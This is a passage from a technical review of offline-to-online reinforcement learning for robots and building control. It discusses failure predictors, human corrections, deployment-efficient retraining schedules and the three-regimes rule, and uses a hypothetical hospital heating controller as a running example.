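To test FARL, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm has to push a puck without losing it over a boundary, hit a ball into a goal under the same condition, push a fragile object around a wall, or push an object past a vase. Each task came with 20 task demonstrations of middling quality, 120 recovery demonstrations from a scripted policy, and 20,000 to 200,000 failure transitions from running the pretrained policy with added noise.

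During a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL had 43.6 percent fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4 on average, with similar or higher returns. The table compares FARL's failed episodes with those of two variants. One replaces the world model with Recovery RL's safety critic, and the other replaces the recovery policy with a planner that uses the world model to search for safe, rewarding actions.

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner |
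|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the robot touches it. On the vase task, FARL's results varied too much between runs for the differences to mean much. Failures are still numerous and, at the hospital's pace of one decision a minute, would amount to between one and five a day.

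Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with three standard constrained algorithms. All three ended with less than half of FARL's return on every task. This comparison covers only returns, so the constrained algorithms may have had fewer failures than FARL.

#### Three tasks on a real robot

A real robot arm then had to push an object around a wall, push an object past a flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf. For each task, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations by remote control, including deliberate failures. During 50 episodes of fine-tuning per task, FARL had 73.1 percent fewer failures than Uni-O4 on average. This figure counts failed steps, so one long accident may count several times.

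Li and colleagues also report that FARL's performance rose by an average of 11.3 percent over its own starting point. Uni-O4 gained 15.0 percent by the same measure.

| Task | Uni-O4 return | FARL return | FARL's final return compared with Uni-O4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 | −1.5% |
| Moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 | +24.7% |
| Soccer | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 | +3.7% |

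FARL started with higher returns on all three tasks, and the final returns on the flower task had standard deviations of 80 or more. The results are good evidence that FARL prevents failures with little loss of return, but weak evidence that preventing failures speeds up learning.

#### The improvement theorem

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why FARL should also improve performance. Let p_risk(s) be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action in state s. Let δ be the amount by which the average advantage of safe actions exceeds that of risky ones, and ε_rec the probability that the recovery policy's own action is risky. Then

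$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}} \;\ge\; \Delta J_{\text{baseline}} + \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}(s)]\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}).$$

If the policy proposes a risky action 10 percent of the time, δ is 2, and recovery fails 5 percent of the time, the middle term is 0.1 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.19.

The baseline "improvement" in the proof is the average advantage of the policy's own actions, which is zero by definition because advantages are measured relative to the policy's own average. The theorem shows that replacing worse actions with better ones raises the expected return of the steps where this happens, but not that the policy learns more from those steps. It may not, since Uni-O4's objective assumes that the current policy chose every action in the batch, and the recovery policy chose some of them.

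The theorem also assumes that δ is positive, meaning that safe actions bring more reward than dangerous ones. This is plausible when a failure ends the task, because a broken object can't reach its target. But if the hospital's reward depends only on energy use, dangerous actions bring more reward, so δ is negative and blocking them reduces reward. δ also describes only the average safe action, so even when it is positive, the recovery policy may pick a safe action that is much less helpful than average. For example, a robot that backs away from the wall is safe but gets no closer to its target.

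The remaining assumption is that the recovery policy finds a safe action with high probability in every state. If a ball is already rolling toward the boundary, there may be no action that keeps it inside. Recovery RL's results on the block task show that recovery can fail even after a warning, though they don't measure how often it fails overall.

### Substituting an expert's action

An expert can replace both the predictor and the recovery policy. In *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare the agent's action with the expert's at every step and use the expert's action if the squared distance between them exceeds a tolerance τ. Their robot tests used a τ of 0.09. With that tolerance, if an expert would set the boiler to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the controller proposes 0.4, the squared distance is 0.04 and the controller's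 setting is used. If the controller proposes 0.2, the squared distance is 0.16 and the expert's setting replaces it.

The agent trains only on the steps where the expert stepped in. The critic learns from what followed the expert's action a_E, and the actor maximizes

$$\sum Q(s,\pi(s)) - \sum \|\pi(s)-a_E\|^2.$$

This resembles TD3+BC, with the expert's corrections in place of the log.

The researchers took the worst of five CQL policies for each task and fine-tuned it for at most 200 episodes. The agents mostly learned to agree with the expert. In Hopper, the number of steps per episode on which the expert disagreed with the agent fell from 264 to 81, and in Walker2d it fell from 253 to 118. Returns changed by less than 2 percent in all three locomotion tasks. On a simulated traffic light, disagreements fell from 457 to 147 and the return rose by about 2 percent.

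The "human" in these tests was another trained policy, which can supply an action at every step. A person would struggle to do that a thousand times per episode. A fixed distance is also a crude measure of danger, because how large a difference is dangerous depends on the state.

### Human corrections on real robots

More recent robot systems let the person decide when to step in. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it is stuck or heading for trouble. The system builds on RLPD and doesn't train the policy offline, but it does keep 20 to 30 demonstrations in a buffer. Its results therefore show what a policy can learn from corrections, but not whether corrections protect a pretrained skill.

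HIL-SERL stores corrections in both its demonstration buffer and its buffer of the robot's experience, but stores the robot's own steps only in the experience buffer. Each batch draws half from each buffer, so the algorithm uses corrections more often. The algorithm has no imitation term, so the robot can depart from a clumsy correction if another action yields more reward.

The robots reached 100 percent success on every task, usually within 1 to 2.5 hours. HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections instead of learning from reward, reached 29 percent on inserting a memory card with the same number of episodes and interventions. Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations but no corrections reached 48 percent on the memory card and zero on assembling a car dashboard. Corrections seem to provide examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, which demonstrations lack.

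Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, tested whether FARL could take over some of the operator's work. Adding it to HIL-SERL on five tasks cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 24.6 percent, but success fell from 81 to 77 percent. With 20 evaluation episodes per task, the drop amounts to four episodes in 100 and could be chance, but the result still doesn't support the theorem's prediction of better performance. Deng and colleagues argue that safety predictors miss a common reason for human help, which is that the robot is in no danger but is making no progress. Their own system starts a recovery when the estimated value stops rising for a while. It reached 88 percent success with 14.6 percent human control.

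#### What a rescue teaches

Suppose a robot grips a card crookedly, and the operator straightens it so the card goes in. The critic may then raise the value of the crooked grip because a success followed, although the robot would have failed alone. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this problem. Luo and colleagues also warn that repeated long interventions ending in success make the critic overestimate values and can destabilize early training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) attributes the problem to treating all transitions in a corrected episode alike.

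The corrections themselves may be poor. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time but were inconsistent when hanging it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, trains a model β of the operator's actions and imposes the limit

$$\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s),$$

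where σ_β(s) is the spread of the operator's actions in that state and κ sets how loose the limit is. The robot therefore stays close to the operator where the corrections are consistent and relies more on its critic where they vary. A separate multiplier for each state enforces the limit.

SiLRI reached 90 percent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. It hung the knot reliably after an hour, while pure imitation fell to 40 percent success as it received more imperfect corrections. Zhao and colleagues also found that correcting every minor mistake slowed learning, because the policy came to depend on help.

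*BEE* (2026) applies a similar limit to each dimension of an action, so a robot can copy a person's height above a slot but not their unsteady angle. It fine-tunes a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into movements. Its success rate averaged 91.2 percent on four tasks, against 57.5 percent for the next best method. *ROVE* (2026) addresses hesitant or mistaken corrections on humanoid robots by learning a value function from data of mixed quality. *Res-HIL* (2026) is closest to the methods that keep the old policy in control. It freezes a pretrained policy and learns only an adjustment to its actions, using the operator's actions as examples and the timing of interventions as part of the reward.

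#### Automating the operator

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a scheduler that gives control to the learning policy, to a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, or to a scripted program for the task. The scheduler periodically makes the learning policy act unassisted to test how much help the policy still needs. Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77 percent of training steps, compared with 54 percent for HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 90 percent, compared with 84 percent.

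Much of the help now came from automatic helpers, which controlled about 55 percent of the steps. When the researchers removed the scripted program in two tasks, success fell to zero in both. Intervention rates are hard to compare between studies. On wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5 percent of steps in the *UniIntervene* tests and 63.1 percent in these tests, although both teams worked at the same university with the same type of arm.

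### Failures missing from the data

A predictor may miss kinds of failure that its data don't contain. FARL's simulated failure data come from the pretrained policy with added noise, so they fit the start of fine-tuning best. A hospital controller might later learn to let the whole building cool overnight and reheat it at dawn, which works until a frosty morning when the boiler can't keep up. If the old controls never did this, the world model has no example of the failure and may predict that the wards will stay warm. Lin and colleagues suspect a similar gap in UniIntervene, whose recovery behavior also stays fixed. UniIntervene still needed human help, which suggests that this behavior didn't cover every failure of the changing policy.

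Updating the predictor online helps only after a new kind of failure has happened. On Recovery RL's block task, online updates mattered much less than pretraining, but the kind of failure stayed the same throughout that task.

False alarms are harder to notice. If FARL's frozen model wrongly predicts that a safe setting will fail, FARL always blocks that setting and never collects the outcome that would reveal the error. A cost critic that overestimates an action's cost can also keep the agent from trying it, but the critic can be retrained if the agent happens to try the action anyway.

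A person can recognize an unfamiliar danger, but only while watching. HIL-SERL's operators usually watched for an hour or two, whereas the hospital's operators would have to watch for months and judge settings whose effects appear hours later. Engineers could instead study each failure and retrain the predictor before a new version of the policy takes over. This is feasible if the policy stays fixed for weeks, but not if it changes every minute.

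## How few policy updates can learning manage with?

If a policy stays fixed for weeks, engineers can test each version before deploying it. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed comparing algorithms by *deployment efficiency*, which counts how many different policies collect data during learning. An algorithm that makes I deployments and collects B transitions in each is sample-efficient if the total number of transitions, I × B, is low, and deployment-efficient if I is low.

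Suppose the hospital's controller learns from 100,000 transitions, about ten weeks of decisions. If the policy changes after every step, that takes 100,000 deployments of one minute each. Nobody can test a policy that lasts so briefly, so the hospital could only approve the learning algorithm and hope that every policy it produces is acceptable. With five batches of 20,000, each policy runs for two weeks. The first is the pretrained policy, so only four new versions take over during the ten weeks, and a fifth follows if the hospital adopts the policy trained on the last batch. Before each release, engineers can try the new version in a simulation of the building, compare its settings with the old version's on recorded frosty nights, and ask clinical staff to approve it. If the new version fails, the old one stays in control.

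Both schedules use the same amount of data, but the second is harder for the algorithm, which has to make a real improvement to the policy from each batch without trying out any of the policies in between.

### BREMEN

Matsushima and colleagues counted deployments in the published code of two standard algorithms. Soft actor-critic changes its policy after every transition, which adds up to between half a million and a million deployments on the running-robot tasks. ME-TRPO, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy inside it, makes 100 to 300. Their own algorithm, BREMEN, needs 5 to 10. After each deployment it does the following:

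1. It trains several networks on all the data so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. It trains a policy to imitate the actions in the latest batch, then restarts the learning policy from this copy, with some randomness added.
3. It simulates episodes with the learned models and picks one of them at random at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit one model's errors.
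4. It improves the policy on the simulated episodes in many small updates.

Each update solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\big] \le \delta,$$

where π_k is the policy before the update and δ limits the size of the step. The cloned start and the small steps are meant to keep the policy near the data without a separate penalty.

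For an idealized version of BREMEN, the policy's distance from the one that collected the data is provably at most the cloning error plus T√(δ/2) after T updates. Here δ is the limit on KL divergence per update, and the maximum possible distance is 1. With δ at 0.01, each update adds about 0.07, so after 15 updates the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. In experiments, which give better evidence, BREMEN's policies stayed closer to the last deployed policy than those of variants that used an explicit KL penalty instead of starting from the cloned policy.

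The main tests used four simulated running robots, with batches of 100,000 or 200,000 transitions and five runs each. BREMEN learned to run from a random initial policy. On the same schedule, soft actor-critic, ME-TRPO and two offline algorithms that retrained after each batch often made no progress, even though the researchers searched extensively for settings that would help soft actor-critic and ME-TRPO. Without the limit on deployments, soft actor-critic needed far less data than BREMEN, so using few deployments can mean a longer wait. For example, the hospital would need almost a year to collect five batches of 100,000 transitions.

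The hospital already has a competent policy, so a second test, in which BREMEN was trained once on a fixed dataset, is more relevant. The dataset held 50,000 transitions, as many as the hospital would collect in five weeks. On HalfCheetah, the policy that collected the data returned 4,138 on average, imitation 4,230 and BREMEN 5,823. On Ant, a four-legged robot, BREMEN scored 1,347 and imitation 1,270, a difference well within the variation between runs.

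The cloning step could cause problems in a building where conditions change with the seasons. BREMEN clones only the latest batch of data, so a policy it trains in May would start from a copy of April's behavior. The learned models would still be trained on the winter data, but the policy would have to relearn how to handle frost by practicing in those models.

### Why deep exploration takes several rounds

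In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out how few deployments are possible in principle. They studied *linear* problems, in which the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. Each episode has H steps, and each deployment collects N episodes, with N fixed in advance. After K deployments, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

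In the worst case, and up to constant factors, the number of deployments is at least

$$K \gtrsim dH \;\;\text{(deterministic policies)}, \qquad K \gtrsim \frac{H}{\log_d(NH)} \;\;\text{(arbitrary policies)}.$$

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so one deployment explores only about one of the dH independent directions in such a problem. A randomized policy can explore many at once, for instance by choosing among several heating plans each morning. Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that nearly reach both limits, using about dH deployments with deterministic policies and about H with randomized ones.

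Randomizing removes the factor d but not H. For example, a policy might have to get through a corridor of 100 locked doors, each with two keys, where using the wrong key ends the attempt. In a batch of 1,024 attempts with random keys, about one will get past the tenth door. The next policy can then open the first ten doors reliably and guess at the following ten, so the whole corridor takes about ten deployments. With a million attempts per batch, each deployment gets about 20 doors further, so a thousand times as much data only halves the number of deployments, to five.

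A single deployment would be enough if the batch could be exponentially large, so Huang and colleagues require the batch size N to grow no faster than a polynomial in d, H and the required accuracy. In their medical example, patients may refuse to continue if the first stage of a treatment doesn't work, which leaves too little data to choose a good second stage. Similarly, a controller that has never let the hospital cool overnight has no data on how to reheat it at dawn, so it has to try the cooling in one batch before it can refine the reheating in the next.

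These bounds assume that learning starts with no data. A log of successful attempts at the first 60 doors would let the first deployment begin at door 61. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments may also be enough when episodes start in a wide range of states. Good offline data can replace some deployments, though the hospital's narrow logs would replace fewer than varied logs would.

The theory is a poor guide to how much data each round needs. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) gives an algorithm that finishes in H deployments with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If d and H are both 10 and the allowed error ε is a tenth of the maximum return, that is ten million episodes, or about 27,000 years of data at one episode a day.

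### The cost of equal batches

An algorithm can find a good policy in few deployments and still perform badly while learning. Qiao and Wang show that no algorithm with the best possible regret can be deployment-efficient if its batches are all the same size.

The best achievable regret over T steps grows as √T. Before the first update, the algorithm has learned nothing, so a first batch of n steps can incur regret proportional to n. To keep the total near √T, n can't be much larger than √T, and equal batches of that size mean about √T deployments. For a million steps, that is 1,000 deployments of 1,000 steps each, so the hospital would need a new version every 17 hours.

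If the batches can vary in size, the known lower limits are far weaker, about H/log T + log log T batches for a fixed d. Short early batches limit the damage while the policy is poor, and later ones can be long. If the first deployment lasts 1,000 steps and each one after it is twice as long as the one before, ten deployments cover a million steps. Qiao and Wang leave open how close an algorithm can come to these limits in linear problems.

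Many theoretical papers let the algorithm choose when to change the policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes learning with *low switching cost*, which limits how many times the policy changes. Huang and colleagues object that such algorithms may require a new policy at any moment, while an organization needs time to prepare and test one. A doubling schedule avoids this problem because everyone knows the update dates in advance.

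Pretraining also weakens the case against long first batches. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an arbitrary policy could collect up to 20,000 less reward than the best policy over a first batch of 20,000 steps. A pretrained policy that is 0.01 per step below the best would collect 200 less.

### Safe DE-RL

Fewer releases don't make each one safe. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues add a safety condition to their framework and call the result *Safe DE-RL*, for safe deployment-efficient reinforcement learning. It requires

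$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_i) - \varepsilon,$$

where J is expected return and π_i is the policy in deployment i. The allowance ε pays for exploration, since a policy that never risks a loss may not learn enough to find the best one.

After each batch, their proposed algorithm trains a cautious policy with a pessimistic offline algorithm and an exploratory policy, which seeks out unfamiliar states, with an optimistic one. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the exploratory policy with probability α and the cautious one otherwise. If the cautious policy earns 10 a day, the exploratory one earns nothing, and α is 0.05, the expected return is 9.5 a day. Collecting a given amount of exploratory data then takes 20 times as many days as it would if the agent explored every day.

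The condition compares each version only with the one before it, so with ε at 0.5, five successive releases could lower the return from 10 to 7.5 without violating it. Comparing every version with the pretrained policy would prevent this. Like other limits on expected return, the condition also permits rare bad days, and here the wards could be cold one day in 20. Huang and colleagues present the idea as a starting point and say the right definition of safety is still an open question.

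### Choosing the release dates

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies when an organization should release policies that it keeps retraining. The method chooses release dates in advance to maximize average performance while limiting the expected number of releases that make things worse. It uses past training runs to estimate the gains and risks. One motivation is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on change control plans, which lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate updates.

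In their mathematical model, the policy's value rises at an average rate μ with random variation σ. The probability that a new version is worse than one from h periods earlier is

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose retraining adds one point a week on average, with a standard deviation of four points. A release after 4 weeks has a 31 percent chance of being worse than the last, and one after 16 weeks a 16 percent chance. If the standard deviation were two points, four weeks would be enough to reach 16 percent. Doubling the noise quadruples the wait.

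Over a long horizon, dividing the permitted number of bad releases by ten adds only a fixed amount to the wait instead of multiplying it. In synthetic tests and on data from a stroke trial, the method achieved higher value than periodic updates under the same estimated risk limit.

The model only roughly matches the hospital case. It covers single treatment decisions and assumes that a release doesn't affect the data for later training. But in reinforcement learning, new behavior is the main source of new information, so waiting also delays learning. Under the limit, a tiny decline and a disaster also each count as one bad release.

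### Staged retraining on robots

Robot researchers have begun to report results from this kind of cycle. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes practical reinforcement learning in general as repeated deployment with offline analysis in between.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained robots on eight tasks in three stages. The policy first learns to imitate human demonstrations. It then goes through several offline rounds. In each round, the algorithm trains IQL critics and a model of the task on all the data so far, and improves the policy with the small clipped updates of Uni-O4. It accepts an update only if the model predicts a gain of at least 5 percent. The improved policy then collects new episodes, and the algorithm trains a fresh imitation policy on the enlarged dataset to start the next round. The last stage is a short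 period of online learning.

The table shows the number of robot episodes in the second and third stages and the success rate, in percent, after each stage.

| Task | Offline-round episodes | Online episodes | Imitation | After offline rounds | After online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into a slot | 821 | 763 | 64 | 90 | 100 |
| Bowling | 249 | 213 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
| Pouring | 741 | 129 | 48 | 92 | 100 |
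| Folding a towel | 896 | 654 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| Unscrewing a nut | 467 | 288 | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 642 | 750 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Removing the used orange | 149 | 240 | 76 | 86 | 100 |
| Folding a box | 608 | 186 | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Average | 572 | 403 | 68 | 92 | 100 |

The offline rounds produced three quarters of the improvement and used an average of 6.8 hours of robot data per task. The online stage used another 5.3 hours. Lei and colleagues kept it short because tuning, resets and approvals make it the most demanding stage on real hardware. In bowling, the only task for which they show the online learning curve, the success rate did not drop when online learning began.

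Each success rate comes from at least 50 trials. A robot that fails 5 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of 50 successes in a row, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a robot never fails. The table compares the later stages only with imitation, so it shows that retraining in rounds can work, but not that it is safer than updating continuously from the same start.

For the hospital, RL-100's imitation step has an advantage over BREMEN's. RL-100's step uses the whole dataset, so data recorded on frosty nights would influence every new version of the policy.

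Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence use a similar cycle in *π∗0.6*. They first train a vision-language-action model with offline reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then train it on demonstrations of a particular task. Next, the robot runs the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert can step in to correct mistakes. The researchers retrain a value function and the policy on the collected data, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

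The value function learns from how each attempt ended, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is less optimal than a Q-function trained on data from other policies, but they found it simple and very reliable. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that labels each action by its estimated advantage. When the robot runs, this input is set to the label for better actions.

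On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

### What a frozen policy protects against

In many experiments, performance collapses suddenly after the first online updates. This can't happen during a stage, because the policy doesn't change. The training errors that cause the collapse can still occur between stages and produce a bad candidate policy, but engineers may catch it before release, whereas an algorithm that learns continuously would already have acted on the errors.

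Each release is also a bigger change than a single online update, because RL-100 may accept many updates before the robot tries any of them. If 80 percent of the accepted updates were real improvements, in line with the accuracy of Uni-O4's test, a release built from ten updates would include about two that made the policy worse.

A fault that reaches deployment stays until someone replaces the policy. If a new version leaves a ward cold for an hour every night, the ward will be cold for 14 hours over a two-week stage. A continuously learning controller might correct the fault after a night or two, or make it worse.

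A fixed policy is at least easier to measure. If the number of cold hours per night has a standard deviation of two, the average over 14 nights has a standard error of about half an hour. Engineers would notice an extra two hours a night but could easily miss an extra half hour. If the policy changed every minute, they couldn't tell which version had caused the problem.

*Position* (2026), which favors continual learning after deployment, argues that relying on people to decide when and how to update a policy wastes the reward signal and keeps performance permanently below what is possible. This is a real drawback, especially when conditions change faster than the release schedule. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a compromise for robot fleets, in which training continues on old and new data but the robots receive updated versions only periodically. The hospital could do the same,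 and it could end a stage early by restoring the previous version as soon as the wards get cold. A building with patients in it needs this option, although Huang and colleagues' definition of a deployment doesn't allow for it because the batch size is fixed.

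## Which method works in which situation?

Whether WSRL or RLPD ranks higher depends on which tasks are tested. WSRL starts online training with the pretrained networks and discards the old data, while RLPD keeps the data but starts with random networks. WSRL does far better on one of the large AntMaze datasets, but RLPD wins by a wide margin on the Adroit ball task.

Lu Li, Tianwei Ni and colleagues explain the conflict in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (revised 2026). They argue that an agent starting online training should protect whichever of its two sources of earlier knowledge performs better, the pretrained policy or the dataset. The policy's performance, J(π₀), is the average return it earns when it runs. The dataset's performance, J(π_D), is the average return of the recorded episodes.

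In the maze, about 10 percent of the recorded episodes reach the goal, but a Cal-QL policy trained on them succeeds 25 percent of the time. On the ball task, every recorded episode succeeds, but the Cal-QL policy succeeds 1 percent of the time. WSRL discards the recorded episodes, which succeed less often than the policy in the maze but more often on the ball task.

### Stability and plasticity

The researchers describe each run with three quantities. The baseline is the better of the two sources:

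$$J^*_{\text{off}} = \max\big(J(\pi_0),\, J(\pi_D)\big).$$

*Stability* measures how far the agent falls below that baseline at its worst, and *plasticity* measures the distance between its worst and best scores:

$$\text{Stability} = \min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{Plasticity} = \max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n).$$

Here π_n is the policy after n rounds of fine-tuning, starting with the pretrained policy π₀. The best score is then the sum of all three:

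$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^*_{\text{off}} + \text{Stability} + \text{Plasticity}.$$

The two invented fine-tuning methods for the hospital both started at 60 and reached 90, and we assume the logs average 50. Method A fell to 20 on the way, so its stability is −40 and its plasticity is 70, which gives 60 − 40 + 70 = 90. Method B fell only to 54, so its stability is −6 and its plasticity is 36, which gives 60 − 6 + 36 = 90.

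The lowest score cancels out of this sum, so the equation holds for any run and can't be used by itself to predict anything. The two terms can also be misleading. Method A has almost twice the plasticity of method B, but only because it collapsed and then recovered. On the ball task, the Cal-QL policy starts 99 points below the dataset, so its stability is already −99 before the first update.

The testable part is the rule about what to protect, which depends on the regime.

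| Regime | Condition | What to protect | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | The policy clearly beats the dataset | The policy | Collect a warmup before updating, or keep the offline algorithm's penalty |
| Comparable | They perform about equally | Either one | Either approach |
| Inferior | The dataset clearly beats the policy | The dataset | Draw half of each batch from old data, and possibly reset the networks |

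Resetting the networks means replacing the pretrained weights with random ones, and the researchers interpret RLPD as doing this. Resetting gives the agent the most freedom to learn but erases all its initial skill.

The regime depends on the offline algorithm as well as the data. On kitchen-partial, the recorded episodes average 59 points. Cal-QL's policy scores 76, while the policy from ReBRAC, an extension of TD3+BC, scores 13. The two policies therefore need opposite treatment, even though they were trained on the same data.

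### The test on 63 settings

The researchers tested 63 settings by combining 21 dataset-task pairs with three kinds of pretraining (Cal-QL, ReBRAC and plain imitation). Each setting had ten runs of 500,000 online steps. In each, they compared the better of two ways of protecting the policy with the better of two ways of protecting the data. They counted the policy and the dataset as comparable if a statistical test showed that they differed by less than 5 points out of 100.

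| Result of fine-tuning | Superior | Comparable | Inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy did better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Protecting the data did better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction matched the result in 45 settings and was the opposite of it in 3. In 9 of the other 15, the rule predicted that one approach would win, but the two did about equally well, so following the rule would not have hurt performance. In the remaining 6, all in the comparable regime, the rule predicted a tie but one approach won. The gaps in that regime were mostly small, below 10 points in 6 of its 8 settings.

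The rule gave a definite recommendation in 55 settings and recommended the worse approach in only three of them. In two of those three, the difference between the approaches was negligible.

Task type explains some of this success. By the published counts, a cruder rule, to protect the policy on running robots and the data everywhere else, would have matched 40 of the 63 results. But nobody could have devised that rule without seeing the results first, and it would have contradicted the result in 12 settings, compared with 3 for comparing returns. Comparing returns therefore helps mainly by avoiding bad choices.

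How well the rule fits the results depends somewhat on the margin. With no margin, the rule matches 46 results and contradicts 5. With a margin of 10 points, it matches only 37 because many more settings count as comparable.

The large critic errors described earlier offer a partial explanation. In two kitchen tasks that the researchers present as representative, discarding the data caused much larger critic errors when the dataset outperformed the policy than when the policy was better.

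### What the winning method costs on the way

The 63 comparisons rank methods by their scores late in fine-tuning. Someone who cares about the transition to online training might choose a different method. The next table covers the superior regime, where the baseline is the pretrained policy's score. It shows, in points, the average worst drop below that baseline and the best policy's average gain over it.

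| Method | Drop within 50K steps | Gain within 50K | Drop within 500K | Gain within 500K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35 | 17 | 40 | 43 |
| Warmup | 33 | 17 | 39 | 47 |
| Offline penalty | 16 | 13 | 20 | 32 |
| Old data | 29 | 16 | 38 | 42 |
| Old data and reset | 62 | −3 | 62 | 40 |
| Offline penalty and old data | 7 | 13 | 12 | 27 |

The warmup leads to the largest gain after 500,000 steps, which would take the hospital almost a year. But before reaching that gain, the policy loses 39 points on average. Keeping both the penalty and the old data limits the loss to 12 points and still leads to a gain of 27.

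Over 50,000 steps, or about five weeks in the hospital, the cautious combination gives up only 4 points of gain and avoids most of the drop. The researchers also conclude that stability matters more when the policy is strong and the online phase is short. However, these figures are averages, and results vary widely between settings. The cautious combination's average drop of 7 points has a standard deviation of 13.

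In the inferior regime, only the two methods that relied on old data without the penalty reached a best score above the dataset's average after 500,000 steps. They beat it by 2 points without a reset and 10 points with one. The methods that protected the weak policy fell short of the average by 18 points with a warmup and 39 points with the penalty.

### When the policy and the data are both good

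The hospital's logs record competent control, so a policy trained on them will probably perform about as well as the control they record. That puts the hospital in the comparable regime, for which the rule includes no recommendation. The test also hardly covers this case, because in seven of the eight comparable settings, neither the policy nor the dataset scored more than 13 out of 100.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained near-optimal policies on expert data, then fine-tuned them in two environments with three methods meant to prevent a collapse: PEX, which keeps a frozen copy of the old policy; PROTO, which penalizes each change to the policy; and an ensemble of ten CQL critics that switches to SAC training online. They used each method's published settings and 15 runs. Each method lost performance in at least one environment, and none fully prevented a severe drop.

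Better starting policies often lost more performance during online fine-tuning, as in the HalfCheetah tests described earlier. Hospitals with the best controllers therefore risk the largest drops and have the least to gain from further learning.

InAC, IQL and AWAC, offline algorithms that kept training online, were steadier and largely avoided the drop, though IQL did so less reliably. The tradeoff was slower learning, and in some settings SAC overtook all three by a clear margin after its initial collapse. InAC did best of the three. Its conservatism did little harm when it started from a near-optimal policy, because there was little left to learn, but it fell behind SAC when it started from a mediocre one.

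Choosing a method is therefore easiest when the controller is already close to optimal, and harder for the hospital, whose controller has skills worth protecting but still has a lot to learn.

The length of offline training may also matter, even after the score stops changing. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity as the fraction of a network's units that are active. This fraction kept falling during offline training after performance had largely leveled off, and policies trained for one or two million steps then improved little online. The paper proposes training a new network to copy the old policy before fine-tuning, which restores the capacity to learn while keeping the policy's behavior. The link between lost plasticity and poor online improvement is a correlation, so other effects of long training could also explain it.

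### Hard tasks where there is little to lose

Some newer benchmarks are so difficult that offline training makes little progress on them. In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026) studied simulated robot arms that must arrange up to four cubes. Their method, AQC, commits to a sequence of actions instead of choosing one at a time, and sets the sequence's length according to the current state. Long sequences suit an arm moving through free space, but an arm near contact with an object has to react at every step.

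AQC trains a separate critic for each sequence length k. Comparing the critics' raw values doesn't work, because the agent then always chooses single actions. AQC instead scores each candidate sequence by

$$\frac{Q^k(s, a_{1:k}) - V^k(s)}{\gamma^k},$$

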